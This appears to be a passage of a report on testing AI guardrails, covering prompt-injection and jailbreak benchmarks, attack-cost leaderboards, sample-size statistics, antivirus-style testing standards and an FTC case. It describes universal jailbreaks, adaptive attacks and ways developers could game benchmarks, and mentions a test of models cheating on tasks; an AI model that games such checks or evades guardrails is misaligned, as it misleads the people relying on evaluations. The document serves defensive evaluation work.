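Test builders combine open and hidden items in different ways. Lakera, the company behind Lakera Guard, runs the Prompt Injection Test (PINT). *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry association. Scale AI's *Fortress* presents a test of dangerous requests about weapons, political violence and crime. Of the three, only PINT was designed for guardrail models.

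| Test | What it scores | Open part | Hidden part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PINT | Injection and jailbreak detectors | Test code and results | All 3,007 inputs |
| AILuminate | Chatbots, with or without a guardrail | 12,000 practice prompts, a tenth of them freely available and the rest on request | 12,000 official prompts and a reserve |
| FORTRESS | Whole AI models | 500 prompts | About 510 prompts |

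Lakera promises never to train Lakera Guard directly on PINT's inputs. Some of those inputs come from public injection datasets, so other developers may have trained on them. Others come from Lakera's own database of attacks, which includes attempts from Gandalf, its online injection game. The promise doesn't cover the rest of that database. If Lakera Guard trained on it, its PINT score would measure in-distribution performance, even if no test item had leaked.

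In the webinar announcement *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, Lakera says that developers have overfitted to all public injection benchmarks so much that the results are uninformative. This claim goes further than the evidence. Liu did find that a high BIPIA score predicts little about other settings, but Liu's tests with public attacks also revealed large differences between detectors. Lakera also says that PINT has a way to produce updated versions of its dataset if developers begin to overfit to it.

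AILuminate makes memorisation easier to detect. MLCommons drew its practice and official prompts at random from the same pool, so the two sets should be about equally hard. A system that does much better on the practice set has probably trained on it. Young's new prompts didn't allow such a matched comparison. However, the random draw also gives developers an advantage, because they can learn the pool's style from the practice set and do well on the hidden one. PIGuard had the same advantage on BIPIA.

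The reserve prompts let MLCommons rotate the official set and watch for overfitting. MLCommons avoided public sources and barred its suppliers from selling the prompts to anyone else, but it did not search the web for copies, according to the paper's checklist.

MLCommons also hides the group of models that judge the chatbots' answers. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a developer could otherwise put those models in front of a chatbot as a guardrail. It would block exactly the answers that those models would rate unsafe, so the system would get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

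Developers can still practise against the hidden judges. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test in which these judges score responses to a random selection of about half the full prompt set. Companies may use the results internally but can't publish them under MLCommons' name. With so many prompts, luck adds little to the best score from 20 attempts, but developers can learn from repeated runs which responses the judges accept.

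Renewal affects AILuminate's grades as well as its prompts. A system's grade depends mostly on the ratio of its share of unsafe answers to a reference system's share. MLCommons bases the reference on the best small open models. If both systems give unsafe answers to 2% of prompts, the ratio is 1 and the grade is "Good". If a later reference system's share is 1%, the same system has a ratio of 2 and drops to "Fair". MLCommons requires publishers to label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete, which at least warns buyers not to compare them with new ones.

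A buyer could also use AILuminate to measure how much a guardrail adds. The OECD catalogue entry *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* says the test works on bare models and on systems with guardrails. Testing the same chatbot with and without the guardrail would separate the guardrail's benefit from the model's own refusals. As with any organisation that keeps a test set, the buyer should know who is involved. Staff from Nvidia, Google and Meta co-wrote the AILuminate paper, and companies that sponsored the project could choose to appear in the first results.

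FORTRESS pairs each hostile prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic and reports two scores. Three AI judges determine the risk score by answering questions about whether a response contains information that would help someone cause harm. The other score is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 13.0 but refused 21% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 had a risk score of 74.4 and refused fewer than 1%. These results don't show how well a separate guardrail would perform.

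An earlier leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, lacked the second score. It ranked models by the number of seriously harmful answers they gave to 1,000 hostile prompts, so a model that refused everything would have come first. Scale AI retired it in January 2025. The two tests use different prompts and count different things, so an old score is weak evidence of how a model would do on FORTRESS.

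The FORTRESS leaderboard combines the public and private prompts, which can hide contamination. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40% of the prompts, and its developer then trains it to refuse the 500 public ones. Its combined rate falls to about 20%, which looks like a real improvement. Separate figures would reveal the contamination, with a rate of 0% on the public prompts and 40% on the private ones.

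### Counting attempts instead of prompts

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that reports what it costs to find a failure. The leaderboard tests AI models together with their safeguards, so it doesn't show how much any one guardrail contributes. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented ones, against each of four models. It looked for "universal" jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cybersecurity.

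If every attempt costs the same and has the same chance of working, then

expected cost of the first success = cost per attempt / chance of success

An attacker who pays $1 per attempt and succeeds in 1 of 60 attempts on average should expect to spend $60 per success. FAR.AI put the actual cost at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could only give a lower limit of about $14,200 for them.

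Attack cost distinguishes between strong systems that would all score close to 100% on an ordinary benchmark. But it depends on the attacker's tools, and FAR.AI says its figures are for an attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. The search left out more complex attacks that respond to the model, and it would not have counted an attack that worked on half of the requests. Some attacks may therefore have succeeded even where the result is "none found".

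FAR.AI gave each company the full findings before publication and left details that could help attackers out of the public report. This was responsible, but outsiders can't fully check the results without those details. Companies can also patch the particular attacks they were shown, so when FAR.AI updates its ranking for new models, it will need some new attacks to tell whether protection has improved more generally.

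Gray Swan, an AI security company, has launched a ranking called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica, which based its report on TechCrunch's, the tracker covers 17 benchmarks of how AI models behave, including their resistance to prompt injection, and also tests whole systems. Within 15 attacks, injections succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

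These rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each of the 15 attacks had the same independent chance of success, 94.3% would correspond to about 17% per attack, and 2.3% to about 0.16%. On a benchmark that allowed only one attack, the rate for the Nvidia model could be about 17%, which would make it look far safer.

Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. It is also releasing 12 benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia, whose model did worst on prompt injection. That result is some evidence that the partnership did not improve Nvidia's ranking, though one bad score can't rule out influence elsewhere. The news-summary site PulseAugur, in *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*, reports that Gray Swan also develops its own security tools and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. An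 OpenAI model came first in the tracker's test of whether models cheat on tasks. There is no sign that the connection affected that result, but the company's funding policy alone can't rule it out.

### What a fixed set can prove

Defences that did well on fixed prompts have failed against attackers who adapt. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a dataset from a public injection contest, notes that systematic testing against such attackers remains limited. A fixed test set can therefore expose a guardrail's weaknesses, but a good score on it doesn't show that the guardrail is strong.

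A guardrail that misses half of a set of known attacks has a real weakness, provided that the labels are sound and the attacks are of the kind it was built to detect. An attacker could simply copy the ones that got through. A perfect score proves much less. If a guardrail catches all 500 attacks in a random sample, its true miss rate on similar attacks could still be as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who tried 500 different attacks would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through:

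1 − (1 − 0.006)^500 ≈ 0.95

This assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who adapts to a particular system would get substantially more unsafe answers than AILuminate measures. In a preliminary study for the project, the testing company PRISM Eval found that the success rate of its prompts could rise from 8%, the rate a fixed set would have recorded, to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment.

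## Rules proposed for checking guardrail claims

Outsiders can check whether a guardrail performs as its developer claims, although no fixed test set can prove that it is strong. Researchers who re-evaluated guardrails have proposed several rules for these checks. Other rules come from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a nonprofit whose members include antivirus companies and the laboratories that test their products.

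AMTSO set out its general rules in its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019). In June 2026 it drafted *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), which cover products that protect AI agents. According to AMTSO's *Documents* page, it adopted the guidelines on 2 September.

### Eight rules and their costs

| Rule | Who proposes or practises it | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
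| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report detection at a fixed low FPR | Jacob and colleagues, Liu | A good F1 that hides false alarms | Thousands of harmless inputs |
| Take harmless inputs from the real application | Liu | An FPR that rises in use | Access to private data |
| Disclose training data or let someone audit it | Liu | Credit for familiarity with the test | Loss of trade secrets |
| Report LODO alongside ordinary splits | Fomin | Credit for recognising datasets | Retraining for every dataset |
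| Release code and the score of every item | Liu | Mistakes that readers can't find | Exposure of private prompts |
| State the version, threshold and input format | AMTSO, Goehausen and Sousa | Tests that nobody can repeat | Very little |
| Give confidence intervals | Goehausen and Sousa | Rankings that depend on luck | Very little |
| Disclose conflicts of interest | AMTSO | Hidden influence on the result | Very little |

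Input format can matter as much as the choice of detector. Sheltron, one of the detectors in Liu's study, accepts a label for the source of a text. When Liu labelled τ-bench's harmless tool outputs "other", Sheltron flagged 85.6% of them. With the label "tool_result", it flagged 4.4%. A tester who used "other" without reporting it could publish a false positive rate almost 20 times too high, and readers couldn't find out why.

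An F1 score can't replace a published threshold, because an operator can't work out the threshold from the F1 score alone. Goehausen and Sousa trained Gate five times on different parts of their data. The best threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%.

Fomin released software for LODO. The retraining it requires is quick for linear probes but could take a great deal of compute for a guardrail with billions of parameters. A developer could at least run LODO on a smaller version, though the gap may differ between sizes.

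Releasing a score for each prompt is harder when the prompts are private. The benchmark's keeper could publish each prompt's ID number and score without its text. Readers could then see whether two guardrails fail on the same prompts, but they couldn't check the labels.

Goehausen and Sousa calculate confidence intervals with the bootstrap. They draw prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they have a new set of the same size. They do this 10,000 times, recalculate each score every time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results. If a competitor's published score falls inside Gate's range, they call the difference noise instead of claiming a win. This is a good rule for any results table, although the range accounts only for chance in which prompts were in the set, not for the choice of datasets.

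AMTSO's standard requires testers to disclose any material conflict of interest they know of. Gray Swan's promise to fund its public evaluations independently goes further, because disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it.

### Checking a claim of 95% detection at 1% FPR

Suppose a developer claims that its guardrail catches 95% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. A minimal replication could work like this:

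1. Before testing, write down the guardrail's version, input template and threshold, and the number of errors that would contradict the claim.
2. Collect 3,000 harmless inputs from the application that the guardrail will protect.
3. Collect 300 attacks of the kind the guardrail is meant to detect, none of which the developer could have trained on.
4. Run all 3,300 inputs at the same threshold.
5. Publish the number of errors of each kind, with the verdict on every input.

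The harmless set has to be large because false alarms are rare. If the true FPR is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarm in *n* independent inputs is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

A guardrail with a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% has about a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of flagging none of 300 harmless prompts. If a guardrail flags none of them, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that its FPR is below about 1%. The bootstrap would miss this uncertainty because every resample would also contain only correct verdicts, giving an interval from 0% to 0%.

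A set of 300 is also too small to be fair to a good guardrail. One with a true FPR of 0.5% would probably raise at least one false alarm and fail:

| Harmless inputs | Most false alarms allowed, to show an FPR below 1% | Chance that a guardrail with a true FPR of 0.5% passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

A guardrail whose FPR is exactly 1%, as claimed, would raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000 inputs and nearly always fail this strict test. The tester should therefore also decide what count would contradict the claim. If the true FPR is 1%, the chance of 40 or more false alarms is less than 5%, so a count that high is good evidence against the developer's claim. A count from 21 to 39 is compatible with the claim but doesn't prove that the FPR is below 1%.

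For the attacks, the tester needs enough prompts to tell a detection rate of 95% from, say, 90%. If *a* and *b* are the two rates and the tester accepts a 5% risk of each kind of mistake, the number of prompts is approximately

*n* = (1.645 × (√(*a*(1 − *a*)) + √(*b*(1 − *b*))) / (*a* − *b*))²

For 95% and 90%, this gives about 290 attacks, which the plan rounds up to 300. A guardrail that catches 95% of attacks would miss 15 of the 300 on average, and one that catches 90% would miss 30. The tester can accept the claim if the guardrail misses 21 or fewer. This rule would wrongly reject the 95% guardrail about 5% of the time and wrongly accept the 90% guardrail about 5% of the time. If the tester is willing to take a 20% risk of accepting the weaker guardrail, about 150 attacks are enough.

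Ranking two guardrails usually takes more prompts, because both scores are uncertain. If the guardrails make unrelated mistakes, a tester needs about 440 attacks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between catch rates of 95% and 90% at the usual 5% significance level. If the better guardrail catches everything the other catches, about 155 attacks are enough.

These calculations assume that the inputs are independent. Three thousand confirmations produced by the same few programs contain much less information than 3,000 different e-mails. The attacks also have to represent those that the claim covers, because a larger sample can't correct for a poor selection of attacks.

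If attacks are rare in the application's logs, labelling may take less work than it appears, because the labeller mainly has to read the inputs that the guardrail flags, perhaps 30 or 40 in this example. A few unnoticed attacks among the rest would hardly change the FPR. The labeller should see the flagged inputs mixed with others and without the guardrail's verdicts, since people who know a message was flagged are more likely to see an attack in it.

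If the developer hasn't published a threshold, the tester has to set one on a separate set of harmless inputs. Even with 3,000 inputs, a threshold set to flag 1% of them could have an actual false positive rate from about 0.6% to 1.4%.

### Services that change during the test

Hosted guardrails are harder to retest because a vendor can update them at any time. The antivirus industry faced this problem when its products began to rely on remote servers. AMTSO warned in its *Best Practices for Testing In-the-Cloud Security Products* (2009) that testers could no longer "freeze" such products and rerun them under the same conditions.

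AMTSO's draft guidelines for agents recommend checking before and after the test that each attack still works without the protection. For a hosted guardrail, the tester could also check whether the service changed by sending the same few hundred inputs on the first and last day. If many verdicts differ, the service has changed or gives inconsistent answers, and a single score would be misleading. Testers should run competing services in the same week and report the dates.

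The vendor might also give the tester a better product than it gives customers. The antivirus industry calls such a product a "golden sample", which AMTSO defines as a version made to perform especially well and not distributed to ordinary users. A tester can reduce this risk by buying access through an ordinary account and not telling the vendor which one.

Access is often the first obstacle. Liu left out commercial services. Even among the detectors that anyone can apply to download, six required a licence agreement, and the developer of another never granted access. A vendor can also write terms of use that forbid customers from attacking the service or publishing test results. If vendors allow only favourable results to be published, buyers will see a biased selection even when every published test is honest. A large customer could ask for the right to publish before it signs a contract.

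Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who find jailbreaks lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which does this kind of research and would benefit from better protection. One remedy is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue testers or close their accounts if they follow certain rules. For guardrails, that promise would have to cover publishing ordinary scores as well as privately reporting new attacks. The company would have to tolerate some hostile traffic and would need a way to tell testers from criminals who claim to be testing.

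### What antivirus testing offers

AMTSO's standard deals mainly with how testers and vendors treat each other. A tester must send vendors its plan between five business days and two months before a public test. The tester can include a vendor's product even if the vendor chooses not to take part. Vendors can publish comments on the plan and the results. The standard also supports disclosing where samples came from and who had access to them beforehand. That disclosure would have helped readers of Mozilla.ai's comparison, because PIGuard had trained on part of the benchmark.

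AMTSO can confirm that a public test followed the standard, but it warns that this doesn't guarantee accurate results. A tester could give proper notice, disclose every conflict of interest and still use mislabelled prompts. Vendors also helped write the rules. The working group for the 2019 standard included employees of CrowdStrike, Kaspersky and Microsoft as well as people from testing laboratories. Their knowledge probably made the rules more practical, but vendors benefit from tests they can prepare for.

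The laboratory SecureIQLab has already applied the standard to guardrails. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a plan for testing products that filter the traffic of AI systems. The plan covers direct and indirect prompt injections, disguised attacks in several languages, and false positives. It also covers much that a classifier may not handle, such as floods of requests and invented citations, so an overall score could be a poor measure of detection alone. According to AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the laboratory gave notice on 23 March and scheduled the test to start on 4 April, which is within the limits. The plan has an opt-out policy, so buyers should check which products are missing from the results.

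AMTSO's draft guidelines for agents are closer to what guardrail buyers need. They address the problem Zhang and colleagues found, in which a guardrail gets credit for the main model's refusals. Suppose an agent resists 60 of 100 attacks without protection and 90 with a guardrail. Under the draft, the 60 attacks that fail without protection don't count as valid tests. The guardrail stops 30 of the other 40, so its prevention rate is 75%. This rate measures the benefit to users of that agent, but an operator with a weaker model would need a new test, because some of the 60 discarded attacks might work on that model.

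The draft gives a product full credit for preventing harm at any stage. If the product misses a planted instruction but blocks the payment that follows, the attack counts as prevented. This scoring makes sense for a buyer comparing complete products. A researcher measuring how well a classifier recognises injections would still have to report its detection rate separately.

The draft also has testers repeat runs when an agent's behaviour varies and report the distribution of outcomes. Vendors may supply some of the attacks, as long as no single vendor supplies a disproportionate share. The draft does not cover the jailbreak resistance of a model by itself.

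Like AMTSO, NSS Labs is trying to set up independent tests. Its white paper, described in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026), proposes a framework for testing guardrails under realistic conditions. F5, AWS and Microsoft supported it. AWS and Microsoft sell guardrails that the framework could cover, so the conflict-of-interest rule would matter here too.

### Government guidance

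NIST released a draft of its guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. The guidance is voluntary and concerns language models and agents, not separate classifiers. Guardrail testers could still follow most advice of this kind, since a guardrail benchmark is also an automated test with fixed items.

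Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, uses generalised linear mixed models to estimate the uncertainty of benchmark scores. It applies this statistical method to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and finds that the method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods do. This could help guardrail testers whose prompts come in groups, such as several versions of one attack, because a simple confidence interval is calculated as if those prompts were unrelated.

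NIST has also started a programme called AITE, which tests models on data their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*, it begins with models that process images as well as text. AITE resembles the face recognition test that Truong and colleagues recommend as a template. Its first round doesn't include guardrails, but NIST could extend it to them.

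Other official guidance either leaves guardrails out or treats them as part of a larger system. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI-testing bodies, excludes safeguard testing from its best-practice document. In *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute proposes five steps for evaluating a developer's protections against misuse. These protections include guardrails, but the institute mainly asks whether a leading AI model as a whole is safe from misuse. The research centre GovAI notes in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is still no agreed way to judge such protections or compare them between models.

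### Standards for jailbreaks

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the ranking it announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Version 1.0 is a baseline of attacks that a leading AI model should withstand, all of publicly documented types that some developers already defend against. FAR.AI's search found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so even a modest standard can expose large weaknesses. Meeting the standard proves much less than failing it, because version 1.0, like the search, leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

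Like the leaderboard, the standard applies to a model together with its protections. To measure one guardrail's contribution, an operator would have to run the attacks with and without it, and test harmless prompts as well.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating for the danger of individual jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, it scores four things from zero to three:

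- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do
- how many kinds of cyberattack it helps with
- how easily someone can use it
- how easily someone can find it

The first score limits the overall rating, so a jailbreak that adds nothing beyond existing tools can't be rated severe. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

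This system rates only cyberattacks, not guardrails, but it could still improve a guardrail test. Two guardrails that each miss 5 of 100 attacks have the same detection rate, but one may miss attacks that achieve little while the other misses attacks that a novice could use to do serious damage. A tester could report misses by severity to show the difference. However, scores from different years would be hard to compare because the baseline rises as ordinary AI models become more capable.

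Anthropic published a similar draft in July 2026, along with a list of the harms that the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 are and aren't designed to prevent. Publishing such a list would be a useful ninth rule for guardrail developers. It takes little work, and it would let outsiders leave out prompts that a guardrail is supposed to allow. Young's test had the problem of including such prompts.

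### Who follows the rules, and what the law requires

Liu follows more of the rules than most testers do, but doesn't set thresholds in advance. Goehausen and Sousa also follow several, but they treat Gate as a black box, so readers can't check how it works or what else it was trained on. Among the larger developers, Meta reports detection at 1% FPR for Prompt Guard 2, while the Qwen team and Mistral rely mainly on F1.

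No law appears to require any of these rules specifically for guardrail claims. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and AMTSO's standard matters only to testers who want its confirmation. In the United States, the closest thing to a legal requirement is the general ban on deceptive business practices in section 5(a) of the Federal Trade Commission Act.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used that law in 2025 against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text and advertised its accuracy as 98%. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company had trained or tuned its model to classify only academic writing, while its customers submitted marketing text. On non-academic AI-generated text, the model was correct about 53% of the time. Workado settled these allegations, and no court ruled on them.

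The case closely resembles the problem with guardrail benchmarks, where a detector does well on the kind of text it was trained on and much worse on what customers give it. The 53% figure is ambiguous, however. In the analysis, it refers to AI-generated text, which would make it a detection rate, but in an FTC press release, it is the accuracy on general-purpose content, which could also include human writing. Neither description gives the false alarm rate.

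The FTC voted 3-0 to approve a final order that bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. Workado must also keep that evidence. The proposed order also required the company to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

The order binds only Workado and covers only detectors of AI-generated content. Section 5(a) is much broader, so the FTC could bring a similar case over a false claim about a guardrail. A developer that advertises "95% of attacks blocked" would probably be at greater risk than one that reports a 95% detection rate on a named benchmark at a stated threshold, because a benchmark score can't support a claim about all attacks.

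The FTC's order doesn't specify a sample size, an FPR or a method such as LODO. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing. The firm expects that companies will probably have to provide information about how they tested and trained their models.
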